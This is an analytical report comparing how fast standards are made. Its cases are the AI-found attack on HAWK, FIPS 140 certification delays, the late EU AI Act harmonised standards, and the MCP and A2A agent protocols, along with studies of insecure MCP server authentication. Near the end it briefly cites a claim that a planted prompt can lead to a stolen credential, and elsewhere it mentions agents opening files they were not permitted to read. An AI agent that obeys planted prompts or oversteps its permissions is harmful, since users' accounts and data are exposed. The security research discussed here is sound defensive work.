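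Anthropic published the attack on 28 July. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), another cryptographer confirmed it on NIST's mailing list within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the post. The designers had already had weeks to consider the attack privately, so their decision was less quick than the public timetable suggests. Doubling the key size would have restored security but removed the efficiency that made HAWK worth choosing.

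The attack can be read as evidence that AI will shorten this kind of review from years to days, but HAWK's designers were more cautious. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that the hard part was finding the right direction. His colleague Daan van Gent thought only one modest step had been missing. Ten months before the withdrawal, Pulles had given a talk, *Hawk* (2025), at a NIST conference with the subtitle "Having Automorphisms Weakens Key". An automorphism is the kind of symmetry the model found. A human also reached similar results later the same week, though this supports Ducas's view less if that person had already seen the published attack.

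The two accounts are compatible. People had spent years narrowing down where to look, and the model then finished the work in 60 hours. AI plainly increased how much attacking could happen in a month. NIST (2026) expected the third round alone to last about two years. There is no reason to wait for the end of a round to act on a known flaw. If several groups run such models against every candidate, two years without a successful attack should be stronger evidence of security than it used to be, and a shorter period might be enough.

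Checking results may then become the slow part. The attack on HAWK was easy to verify because anyone could run it and see whether it produced the key. The attack on AES is too large to run. The model took about a week to find it, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. A test that makes an agent misbehave is more like the HAWK attack, since a reviewer can rerun it. A claim that no such test exists would be much harder to check.

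The competition's rules may have contributed to HAWK's weakness. A new scheme had to be clearly better than existing lattice schemes, and Ducas said his team had gone "one step too far" in pursuit of efficiency. In November 2026 a group of cryptographers suggested different priorities in response to another Anthropic result, a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of lattice used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack needs vastly more computation than attacks that are already far from feasible, but that improvements are likely. The group recommended continuing to adopt the standards, combining them with schemes based on other mathematics, and building systems so that any scheme can be replaced quickly. It also urged NIST to standardise more varied designs, even if they are less efficient.

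### FIPS 140: when a fix needs a certificate

Software can implement a sound algorithm incorrectly. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must therefore buy products whose cryptographic module, the part that does the encryption, has been validated against the requirements in FIPS 140. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) describes how accredited independent laboratories test each module and how NIST and its Canadian partner then review the results. More than 1,000 validated modules are active.

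The certificate applies only to the version that the laboratory tested. If the manufacturer fixes a vulnerability discovered later, the fixed version is strictly no longer validated. An agency may then have to choose between a certified module with a known vulnerability and a fixed module without a certificate. The rules now require little more than paperwork for a change that doesn't affect security. Fixes to publicly listed vulnerabilities have a separate route, in which the laboratory tests the change and a limited part of the rest of the module, and reviewers give the case priority. FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal use, went further in 2025 and accepted patched versions from the same line of updates as a validated module, treating known faulty code as a greater danger than a fix without a certificate.

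New algorithms have no such short cut, and the move to post-quantum cryptography shows how long the delay can be. OpenSSL, a free library used in many products, added the post-quantum algorithms ML-KEM and ML-DSA in April 2025. Hurst (2026) found in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that the library's validation certificate came about 19 months later, in November 2026. By December, only 23 of the 854 validation records he examined covered either algorithm. Browsers were already using post-quantum key exchange by then, while the users with the strictest security rules were among those waiting longest for it.

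Customers may still have to wait after the certificate is issued, because a supplier may have built the old library into its program. Updating the computer does not replace that library, so the customer needs a new release of the whole product. Hurst pointed out that an organisation can have a deadline to migrate but no approved product to migrate to.

New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Otto reported that an executive order requires federal agencies in general to complete the transition by 2030 instead of 2035, while Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, gives the deadline as 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the new weaknesses are, plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027.

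The government can also retire old certificates. The previous edition, FIPS 140-2, dated from 2001, the year researchers broke WEP. Certificates issued under it moved to "Historical" status on 21 September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). Agencies may keep modules with these certificates in existing systems if they accept the risk, but should not buy them for new ones.

### The cases compared

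| Case | Who could force an upgrade | How long it took | What slowness bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi encryption | The Wi-Fi Alliance for newly certified products, and the payment-card industry for shops | From the 2001 attack, 14 months to WPA, 34 months to 802.11i and almost nine years to the ban in card systems | Stronger encryption that outlasted the interim fix, but with a flaw that went unnoticed for 13 years |
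| TLS 1.3 | Browser makers could drop the oldest versions, but nobody could make every server adopt the new one | 52 months to write, two more to reach major browsers, and still incomplete in government systems in 2026 | Attacks found before release, and a design that worked with old network equipment |
| Web certificates | Browser makers | Days to reject DigiNotar, 19 months to reject Symantec, and almost four years from the vote to 47-day certificates | Time for websites to change issuers and automate renewals |
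| NIST's post-quantum standards | The US government, for its own systems and suppliers | 30 years from Shor's result to the standards, nearly eight of them in the competition, with federal deadlines of 2030 or 2031 | Rainbow and SIKE failed before anyone had to rely on them |
| HAWK | Nobody needed to, because it was not in use | About three years from submission to withdrawal | A weak scheme never became a standard |
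| FIPS 140 validation | The US government, through purchasing rules | About 19 months from OpenSSL's release to its certificate | An independent check of the software, while regulated users stayed on older algorithms |

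## Formal bodies at work on AI: the European AI Act standards

Standards carry less force under the EU's AI Act than FIPS 140 does in US government purchasing. The Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A company may meet those rules in any way it can defend, but following a harmonised standard makes its compliance much easier to defend. By late October 2026, only one such standard existed, more than three years after the European Commission asked for a full set.

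### What the law leaves to standards

Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and European standards have supplied the technical detail. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but a standard has to specify how to measure accuracy.

The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the rules). CEN and CENELEC write the standards. The Commission then assesses each one and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Citation gives companies that follow the standard a presumption of conformity, so authorities have to prove that they break the rules. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to articles of the Act.

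Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Kroet (*EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*) that companies could develop high-risk systems without the standards, but that they would make compliance "much easier".

### Two missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, while Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the law. The final text appeared in July 2024, nine months before the standards were due.

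According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline and then the August 2025 deadline in the Commission's revised request. The August date was already unrealistic when the Commission issued the revised request in June, since Kroet had reported in April that the standards would not be ready until 2026.

The Commission knew about the drafts' problems by then, because about a dozen officials had reviewed all of them in February 2025, two months before the first deadline. It later told the European Ombudsman that the main faults concerned the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. At the time of the review, the committee had not yet settled what belonged in which document.

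### The shortcuts of October 2025

On 30 September that year, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until it had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. On 14–16 October they adopted two exceptional measures intended to make the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

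As at ISO, a European standard normally has two ballots, one at the public enquiry and a second called the Formal Vote. Under one measure, the boards allowed JTC 21 to skip the Formal Vote and publish straight after a positive enquiry. Under the other, a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them for information and final comments.

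Some experts in the working groups objected. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce for the committee, reported their concerns without naming the experts or giving their arguments. It added that the committee's chair had prepared a plan that took the concerns into account.

Consensus depends on people being able to change a text while it is still open. A possible concern about the new rules is that a national body could vote yes, attach a serious comment and then see the standard published without an answer to it. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* says that JTC 21 will address such comments in the next version and start preparing it immediately after publication. It describes the measures as exceptional and temporary, and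 adds that the working groups will still see every draft and that the enquiry will remain open to all national members and stakeholders.

The enquiry soon proved to be a safeguard. On 14 October, the day the boards began their meeting, the responsible working group unanimously agreed on prEN 18286, a draft European standard (prEN) on quality management. The draft failed the enquiry, which closed on 22 January 2026. ETUC's February 2026 issue reported that it missed both thresholds, one for the number of national members in favour and one weighted by population. National bodies and others sent 1,288 comments.

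So the first requested standard to reach an enquiry could not use the shortcut. The working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to discuss disputed responses to the comments, and Lumenova AI (2025) reported that the revised text then went through formal approval. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October, exactly a year after the unanimous agreement.

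### One standard by late 2026

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) described the new standard with the words "This standard changes everything". The rest of the set was much further behind. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed the other main documents as drafts in July. The table combines this data sheet with the last steps that ETUC reported.

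| Subject | Document | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft finished and sent to the Commission, December 2025 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, now in three parts | Sent to the Commission before the enquiry, early 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Due to reach the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
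| Bias | prEN 18283 | Due to reach the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Under redrafting after a Commission review, December 2025 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Editorial team restarted, December 2025 |

On 21 October 2026, European Parliament Research still counted one harmonised standard, with the others in development. The enquiry on EN 18286 took 12 weeks, so any draft that had not started its enquiry by 21 October could not meet the fourth-quarter target.

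The EU had already postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments under which those rules would apply only once standards and other support were in place. The final version, Regulation 2026/1744, moved the start for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave final approval on 29 June, five weeks before the original August 2026 start, although European Parliament Research dates the adoption to 29 May. The regulation gives the late standards as one reason for the delay.

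Because of the delay, companies did not have to comply without standards, but the people the rules protect must wait another 16 months. If the risk-management draft keeps its December 2025 content, that content will also be two years old when companies first have to follow the rules it supports.

### Why it took so long

The request was so broad that a single set of standards has to serve both a hiring tool and a system that helps run a power grid. The documents also depend on one another, since the risks a company identifies affect what it should log. JTC 21 set up a "technical coherence forum" to look for gaps and overlaps. It also had plenty of other work. By July 2026 it had published 18 documents and had 35 more in development, and its output that year included a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. The boards' freeze on new projects suggests they thought the other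 work was taking people away from the requested standards.

The committee could not simply adopt existing texts because the law set new requirements. The risk-management standard has to cover risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The Commission's checklist also calls for reproducible tests and for requirements clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. By autumn 2025 the cybersecurity group had finished its discussions with the other groups and shared its draft for a preview. The Commission found so much to improve that the group undertook what ETUC's December issue called a comprehensive redrafting exercise. From then on the Commission would check every requested standard before its enquiry. This adds a step, but it should prevent CEN and CENELEC from publishing a standard that the Commission then refuses to cite.

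At the committee's November 2025 meeting, Commission representatives attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. A month later, well past both deadlines, the group writing the dataset standard was still asking for more contributions. Most experts on such committees either rely on an employer to pay for their time or work unpaid. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme, has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European experts working on digital standards, or less than €8,000 each on average. People who know how to test an advanced AI system can probably earn that quickly elsewhere.

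The committee is short of experts even though about 200 participants from 22 European countries registered for its November meeting, because reading a draft and objecting to it takes much less time than writing one. The working group on risk management had to go through more than 400 "reconsideration requests", which ask it to look again at how it has handled a comment. When the boards gave the six late drafts to a few people who were already active, they were treating the size of the committee as part of the problem.

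The consensus rules account for roughly two-fifths, at most, of the delay to EN 18286, the quality management standard. It was adopted more than 14 months after the first deadline, and less than six of those months fell between the end of the failed enquiry and adoption. A positive vote could have saved only those last months, and the standard would then have been published with the comments unanswered. The same voting rules apply to every draft, yet EN 18286 finished first. It covers how a company organises itself and could build on older management standards. Drafts that need more technical content, such as those on datasets and cybersecurity, fell further behind, probably more because of too few people and too little settled knowledge than because of the votes.

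Commercial conflict may have slowed JTC 21, as Simcoe found it did at the IETF. Outsiders cannot repeat his study on JTC 21 because the committee does not publish its experts' affiliations.

### The complaint about transparency

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September (Anjinho, 2025).

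The Commission had already turned down much of this. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) declined to share member lists and minutes with the public, citing data protection and copyright, and suggested that interested people join through their national standards body. In its reply to the Ombudsman it added that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It had told the complainant that the responsible department did not hold the documents, though it also acknowledged that five officials in the unit supervising the Act could open the committee's folders. The Commission argued that a court ruling requiring public access to finished harmonised standards does not cover drafts and minutes, because they have no legal effect.

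The Commission relied on a survey by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness to answer the charge that industry dominates the committee. It read the survey as showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. The survey had 146 responses from 195 eligible participants, and ETUC's newsletter warned that they might not be representative. A headcount also gives little idea of who writes the text. The Commission thought it reasonable for industry to play a central part, because the work needs technical specialists and companies are the main users of the standards.

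In April 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work, but wanted to know whether it could legally require more openness from the standards bodies. In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviews their standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency and made other suggestions.

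Confidentiality also makes it harder for outsiders to catch technical flaws early, a problem the inquiry did not set out to examine. Researchers could attack TLS 1.3 while it was still a draft because the IETF publishes its drafts. Outsiders see a JTC 21 draft only at the enquiry stage, when the committee wants to finish. An outsider who knows that a proposed test for AI systems doesn't work has to join a national delegation to say so earlier.

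### Whether the standards cover agents

None of the scopes ETUC published for the requested standards mentions agents, tool use or multi-step action. The scope of EN 18286, which StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* reproduces, refers to organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. This wording does not exclude agents. The Act classifies AI systems by purpose, so an agent that screens job applicants is as much a high-risk system as an older program that ranks them. An agent that repairs a company's code would probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

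A standard's general wording can remain accurate even after it has become outdated. The planned standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers the logging of "events in AI systems". For an agent, the events that matter after an accident include every tool it called and everything it had read beforehand. Unless the detailed clauses require logging these, a company could conform without keeping a useful record. JTC 21 is also working with ISO and IEC on methods for evaluating language systems by the quality of their results. A test of the result alone would miss cases where an agent produced an excellent result but opened files it had no permission to read.

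ISO and IEC's own committee on AI has started at an earlier step, defining terms. In October 2025, it planned to amend two basic documents from 2022, one on AI concepts and one on machine-learning systems, to add terms for "agentic AI". Amendments to the same documents for generative AI won approval only around the end of 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT, and still had comments to resolve. At the same pace, the terms for agents would arrive in about 2028.

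### ISO/IEC 42001 and its European counterpart

JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 to fill the gap between the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 had looked like an obvious starting point for Europe when it appeared in December 2023, while JTC 21 was still at an early stage. But adamleonsmith recalled in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office had indicated by May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act. The Commission found that the two differed fundamentally in what they meant by "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems.

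BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared ISO/IEC 42001 with the Act's article on quality management. The Act requires a company to design, verify and validate each AI system under set procedures. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the company's processes and lets it choose which controls to apply. The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, and BSI found nothing on this in ISO/IEC 42001.

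ISO/IEC 42001 goes out of date slowly because it is so general. A company that bought a chatbot in 2023 and replaced it with an agent in 2026 could keep the same certificate, provided it ran the new system through the same process. A customer can learn little from that certificate about how the agent behaves.

EN 18286 is more specific about a company's duties but hardly more specific about what the company's AI does. Lumenova AI reported that the standard's presumption of conformity covers only the first paragraph of the article on quality management and one sentence of the article on technical documentation. The standard therefore depends more on the law than on the technology, and a change to the Act could make it outdated sooner than a new generation of agents would. The drafts on accuracy, robustness and human oversight deal more directly with what an agent does, but they are among those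 still missing.

### A code of practice in nine months

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and many agents run on models of this kind. The Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026. It relied instead on a code of practice, which thirteen independent experts wrote as chairs and vice-chairs at the AI Office's invitation. Around a thousand companies, academics and other participants could comment on successive drafts. The work began on 30 September 2024, and the final text came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The process took just over nine months, whereas EN 18286 took about 41 months from the Commission's request to its citation.

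Much of the difference comes from who had to agree. The chairs, like WHATWG's editors, had to listen to comments but did not need to win a vote of national bodies. The code also had less legal force, so companies had less reason to keep fighting clauses they disliked. The Commission has endorsed the code and treats it as a practical way to comply, but companies may decline to sign, and only a harmonised standard carries the presumption of conformity. The code addresses a small number of model developers, while the high-risk standards have to work for thousands of companies.

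The code should also be easier to revise. Revisions need no enquiry or Formal Vote, and the Act directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the code's review and adaptation, especially as standards emerge. The companies that signed would still have to accept the new version, so a much more demanding revision could lose signatories.

Because the code was written quickly, it left some questions for later. One commitment requires developers to decide who is responsible for managing the most serious risks, and divides the job into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, 15 months after the code, is devoted to interpreting that commitment and includes a detailed checklist for companies. The Commission can update a checklist without reopening the code.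 If the Commission later requests standards for these models, the people drafting them will have a finished text to start from, which JTC 21 never had for high-risk systems.

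## Agent protocols written by open-source projects: MCP and A2A

A protocol for AI agents went from nothing to its fifth version in the 41 months that EN 18286 took. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) to connect agents to each other. Both are code-first projects, and other programmers build on their open-source libraries.

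MCP and A2A carry logins, permissions and requests for approval, so a mistake in either protocol can expose people's accounts and files, even though neither sets limits on what an agent may do.

### A meeting request through both protocols

Suppose a buyer asks an agent to arrange a meeting with a supplier. The buyer's calendar program has an MCP server, and the application that runs the agent contains an MCP client. The client asks the server which tools it offers. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the details the tool needs. The AI model reads the descriptions and chooses a tool, and the client sends a message like this one, slightly simplified:

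```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_free_hour",
    "arguments": { "date": "2026-12-08" }
  }
}
```

The server responds that 14:00 is free. The application may then add this response to the text the model works from (Sun, Liu and colleagues, *MCPGuard*, 2026).

The supplier has its own agent, so the next step uses A2A. The buyer's agent goes to a standard address on the supplier's website and fetches an "agent card" listing the ways to reach the supplier's agent. It then sends a message proposing 14:00, and the supplier's agent opens a task. According to *A2A v1.0*, the Agentic AI Foundation's guide for developers, a task can be in progress, completed, rejected or waiting for a login. Unlike a calendar tool, which does one fixed job when called, the supplier's agent may take hours and then refuse.

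### Who decides what goes into MCP

MCP had no formal governance for its first eight months. On 31 July 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced roles and a procedure for Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), through which anyone can suggest a change. The procedure borrows from those of the programming languages Python and Rust.

In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) with MCP as one of its first projects. Willison (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, listed eight founding members in the top tier, which costs $350,000 each: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Agentic AI Foundation later announced 97 more members.

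The Model Context Protocol governance document gives seats to individuals and reserves none for companies, so those fees do not buy a vote on the protocol. Maintainers look after one area each, such as the library for a particular programming language. Six core maintainers and two lead maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on proposals. The lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, but the changes need approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from the Linux Foundation's legal entity for the project.

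One lead maintainer, David Soria Parra, co-invented MCP. The other, Den Delimarsky, works at Anthropic and took the post in April 2026, as Model Context Protocol (2026) announced. The move to the foundation therefore changed MCP's legal home more than it changed who makes the final decisions. MCP has no equivalent of WHATWG's Steering Group of competing companies. But if its lead maintainers used their veto often, they would find it hard to keep other companies' engineers.

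Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* require more working software than most standards bodies do. A proposal needs a working group's backing and goes dormant if it finds none within 180 days. The core maintainers can accept it only if it also has a prototype that reviewers can run. To become final, it then needs specification text and a finished reference implementation. If it changes how software visibly behaves, it also needs a conformance test that the reference implementation passes. A separate file must match every "MUST" and "SHOULD" in the proposal to a check or record why there isn't one.

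MCP's rule is stricter than the IETF's rule for entry-level standards but weaker than its rule for an Internet Standard, because MCP requires only one implementation. If the same people write the text and the only implementation, they may never notice that a sentence can be read in two ways.

The need for a working group also affects which subjects move forward. In *I Mapped Every MCP Working Group, Interest Group, And Extension*, Lane (2026) reported that the group on agents became an interest group on 16 October 2026. Interest groups discuss problems but cannot sponsor proposals, so members of the agents group must now find or form a working group before they can change the text.

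### Five releases, and whether adoption slows them

MCP names each version after its date. The table shows the time between versions and the changes to authorization (the rules for whether a program may act for a user). The authorization changes come from *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026), which draws on the project's change logs.

| Version | Days since the previous one | Change to authorization |
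|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | – | No rules, so each developer decided |
| 26 March 2025 | 141 | A framework built on OAuth, a common login standard |
| 18 June 2025 | 84 | Protection against a server obtaining access meant for another service |
| 25 November 2025 | 160 | A new recommended way for client programs to identify themselves |
| 28 July 2026 | 245 | The older way marked for removal, and a new check on which login service has replied |

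The average gap between versions of the MCP specification is about five months, but the last three gaps grew from 84 days to 160 to 245. MCP's use also grew quickly over the same period. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP libraries, four times the level at the start of the year. Downloads are a poor count of users because automated systems download the same library repeatedly, but a great deal of software now depends on the protocol.

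Wide use explains some of the slowdown. The maintainers locked the text of the latest version on 21 May and gave others the remaining 68 days before release to test it. This was reasonable because thousands of servers could break. But without those 68 days, the gap between versions would still have been 177 days, longer than the previous one. The rest of the slowdown probably reflects the size of the redesign, which the core maintainers began planning at a meeting in December 2025. Four gaps are also too few to establish a trend, and the first was longer than the second.

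The next gap between versions may be a worse guide to speed than the earlier ones, because since July 2026 developers can add features as extensions, which have their own maintainers and version numbers. The core text could change less often while the extensions keep changing. Even at the latest pace, with 68 days from lock to publication and 245 days between versions, the content would be just over six months old on average.

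### The release of July 2026

According to its announcement, the release candidate was the largest revision of the Model Context Protocol since launch. Its main change was to remove sessions. Suppose a calendar company runs three copies of its server to share the load. Under the November 2025 version, a client and server first exchanged setup messages, and the server could assign the client a session ID. If it did, every later request had to include that ID and reach the same copy of the server, unless all three copies shared a record of open sessions. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* notes that a request failed if it reached a server that had no record of the session.

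In the new version, every request carries the protocol version and the client's name and abilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. If a server has to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it gives the basket a number, and the model includes that number in later requests. A core maintainer from Microsoft explained in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) that sessions had made large deployments complex even when the tools had nothing to remember.

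The release also changed how a server requests input from a user during a task. For example, a tool that is about to delete three files can reply that it needs confirmation. The client then asks the user and repeats the original request with the answer attached. A server may request input only while it is handling a request from the client, which earlier versions recommended but did not require. Users should therefore see only prompts related to something they or their agent started. This gives servers a dependable way to get human approval, but the protocol doesn't specify which actions need it.

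Some of the changes broke existing software. Developers who relied on session numbers had to rewrite that part of their servers, which PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) presented as a burden on advertising companies. Developers who had built on Tasks, a feature for long-running jobs, also had to migrate. Tasks had entered the November 2025 version as an experiment, and use in real products exposed enough problems that the maintainers redesigned it eight months later and made it an extension. Running code helped here by revealing the problems before Tasks was a settled part of the standard.

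To make later changes less disruptive, the maintainers adopted a policy that requires a feature to keep working for at least twelve months after it is deprecated. They immediately marked three older features for removal. They wrote that they did not intend breaking changes to be the norm.

MCP's maintainers had expected the four main libraries, for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, to support the new version within the ten weeks of testing. All four did by release day, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). The specification and working software therefore arrived together, which had not happened with OSI. Existing servers still have to be updated separately, because each owner has to install the new library and often change other code.

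Frequent change causes problems even between releases. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed a sample of remote servers for twelve weeks and found that the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. The study attributes most of the decline to compatibility conflicts as servers changed. It also found that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the original tools by the latest versions, so an agent might find a tool it had learned to use altered or missing. Server owners made those changes, so the specification cannot explain all of them, and some owners may have abandoned their projects.

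### How A2A handled its own break

A2A reached version 1.0 in about March 2026 and, like MCP, broke older software. Unlike MCP, which had changed how programs connect, A2A changed the names used in their messages. The command "message/send" became "SendMessage", and the task state "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING". The new version also changed how a program recognises whether part of a message contains text, a file or structured data. A program that supported only version 0.3 could receive a version 1.0 message intact but fail to read it.

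A2A's developers eased this with a compatibility mode that lets the libraries handle both versions. But the JavaScript library did not reach 1.0 until 22 July 2026, four months after the text was frozen. The foundation's guide advises developers to plan around that delay, because the project now has libraries in six languages and they are released at different times. MCP's developers avoided most of the problem by freezing the text and then giving library developers ten weeks before publication. That wait is worthwhile for a standard that people mostly use through libraries. It makes the text slightly older at publication, but it can let people start using the standard months sooner.

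### Security in the text and on the servers

MCP began as a way to connect programs on a user's own computer, where a login matters less, and its first version had no authorization rules. Developers soon put servers on the open internet, so the March 2025 version added OAuth, which lets a user give a program access to an account at another service through a temporary key, called a token, instead of a password. The June version required servers to check that a token was meant for them, so that a malicious service could not reuse it elsewhere.

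The specification gained a login framework 141 days after launch and this further protection after 225. Both came faster than Wi-Fi's interim fix, which took 14 months. The speed is less impressive because OAuth already existed and the designers could have included it from the start.

Deployed servers changed much more slowly. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) found 7,973 working servers on the public internet. About 14 months after the login framework appeared, 40.55% of them let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of the open servers in the study's sample were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal.

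Adding a login did not make a server safe. The researchers could fully test 119 of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth, and every one had at least one flaw. The most common flaws, found in 96.6% of those tested, concerned automatic registration, in which a client program registers with a login service it has never dealt with. Many services accepted the client's details without checking them, which could let an attacker take over a user's account. The researchers chose only servers that offered automatic registration, so the 96.6% figure applies to servers of that kind and not to MCP servers in general.

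Zhou and colleagues blamed the flaws partly on a specification that changed too fast for developers to follow. Many developers had apparently built just enough for programs to connect and left out the security checks. But developers also neglect such checks when a specification is stable. An earlier study that the researchers cite found that 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth services left at least one known threat unaddressed, although OAuth had been around for years. Testers could get past one safeguard against stolen login codes at 43% of the ordinary services that supported it and at 68% of the MCP servers, so the changing specification may have made matters worse.

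Later counts give no sign of rapid improvement. In July, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 servers and found that 91.8% did not use OAuth. Some of these may use a simpler key, so not all of them were necessarily open to everyone. In December, *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) reported that 53% of 8,774 remote servers in a registry had no authentication. The rise from 40.55% doesn't show that things got worse, because the new figure comes from an engineer's personal blog and a registry lists different servers from those an internet scan finds.

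Of the 464 servers in one of Padilla's scans, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) discarded 52.4% of the servers listed in online directories because they were placeholders, inactive copies or projects without working code. Many of the servers these studies count are short-lived experiments whose owners will probably never read a new version of the specification. Researchers have little access to the servers that matter most, which run inside companies.

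#### The libraries in between

Most developers use an official library instead of writing the protocol code themselves, so a single library can fix or spread a fault across thousands of servers. On 20 October 2026 the project published five security notices for its TypeScript library. *MCP-SDK* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that one of them concerned servers that accepted tokens issued for a different service. The specification had required servers to check for this since June 2025, 16 months before the notice. For three of the five faults, including that one, developers had to change their own code or settings as well as install the new library.

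Conformance tests had also missed errors. Sun and colleagues examined the official Python and TypeScript libraries, which passed all 42 official checks that applied to them, and confirmed 13 places where the Python library failed to enforce the specification and 19 where the TypeScript library did. The Python library accepted 1,001 for a value that should lie between 0 and 1, which is probably harmless. But a library that doesn't check web addresses may pass a malformed one to software that tries to open it. When the researchers tried two malformed addresses on 32 public servers, with permission, all 32 accepted them.

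The official tests send messages to a running program and check the replies, so they can miss rules that the library never enforces internally. MCP's requirement to match every "MUST" to a check should help with new proposals, but it doesn't cover rules that were already in the text.

#### Old features and new risks

Automatic registration shows how the deprecation policy can work against security. The March 2025 version recommended it, the November 2025 version recommended a safer alternative over it, and the July 2026 version marked the old method for removal. Under the twelve-month rule, MCP's maintainers cannot remove it before July 2027, 28 months after it entered the text. Removing it at once would have cut off many clients. Browser makers faced the same choice over Symantec's certificates, but they could make every user's browser enforce the date they chose, while MCP's maintainers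 cannot control other companies' servers.

The July version also brought new risks. In June, SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarised an analysis by the security company Akamai, which warned that servers without sessions may give the client information they used to keep themselves, and that an attacker could alter it before it comes back. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argued that the release moved security duties from the protocol to developers. If so, the duties now fall to the people who were slowest to apply the login rules. Akamai's warning did appear a month before the final text, though, and outsiders could not have given such a warning about a confidential JTC 21 draft.

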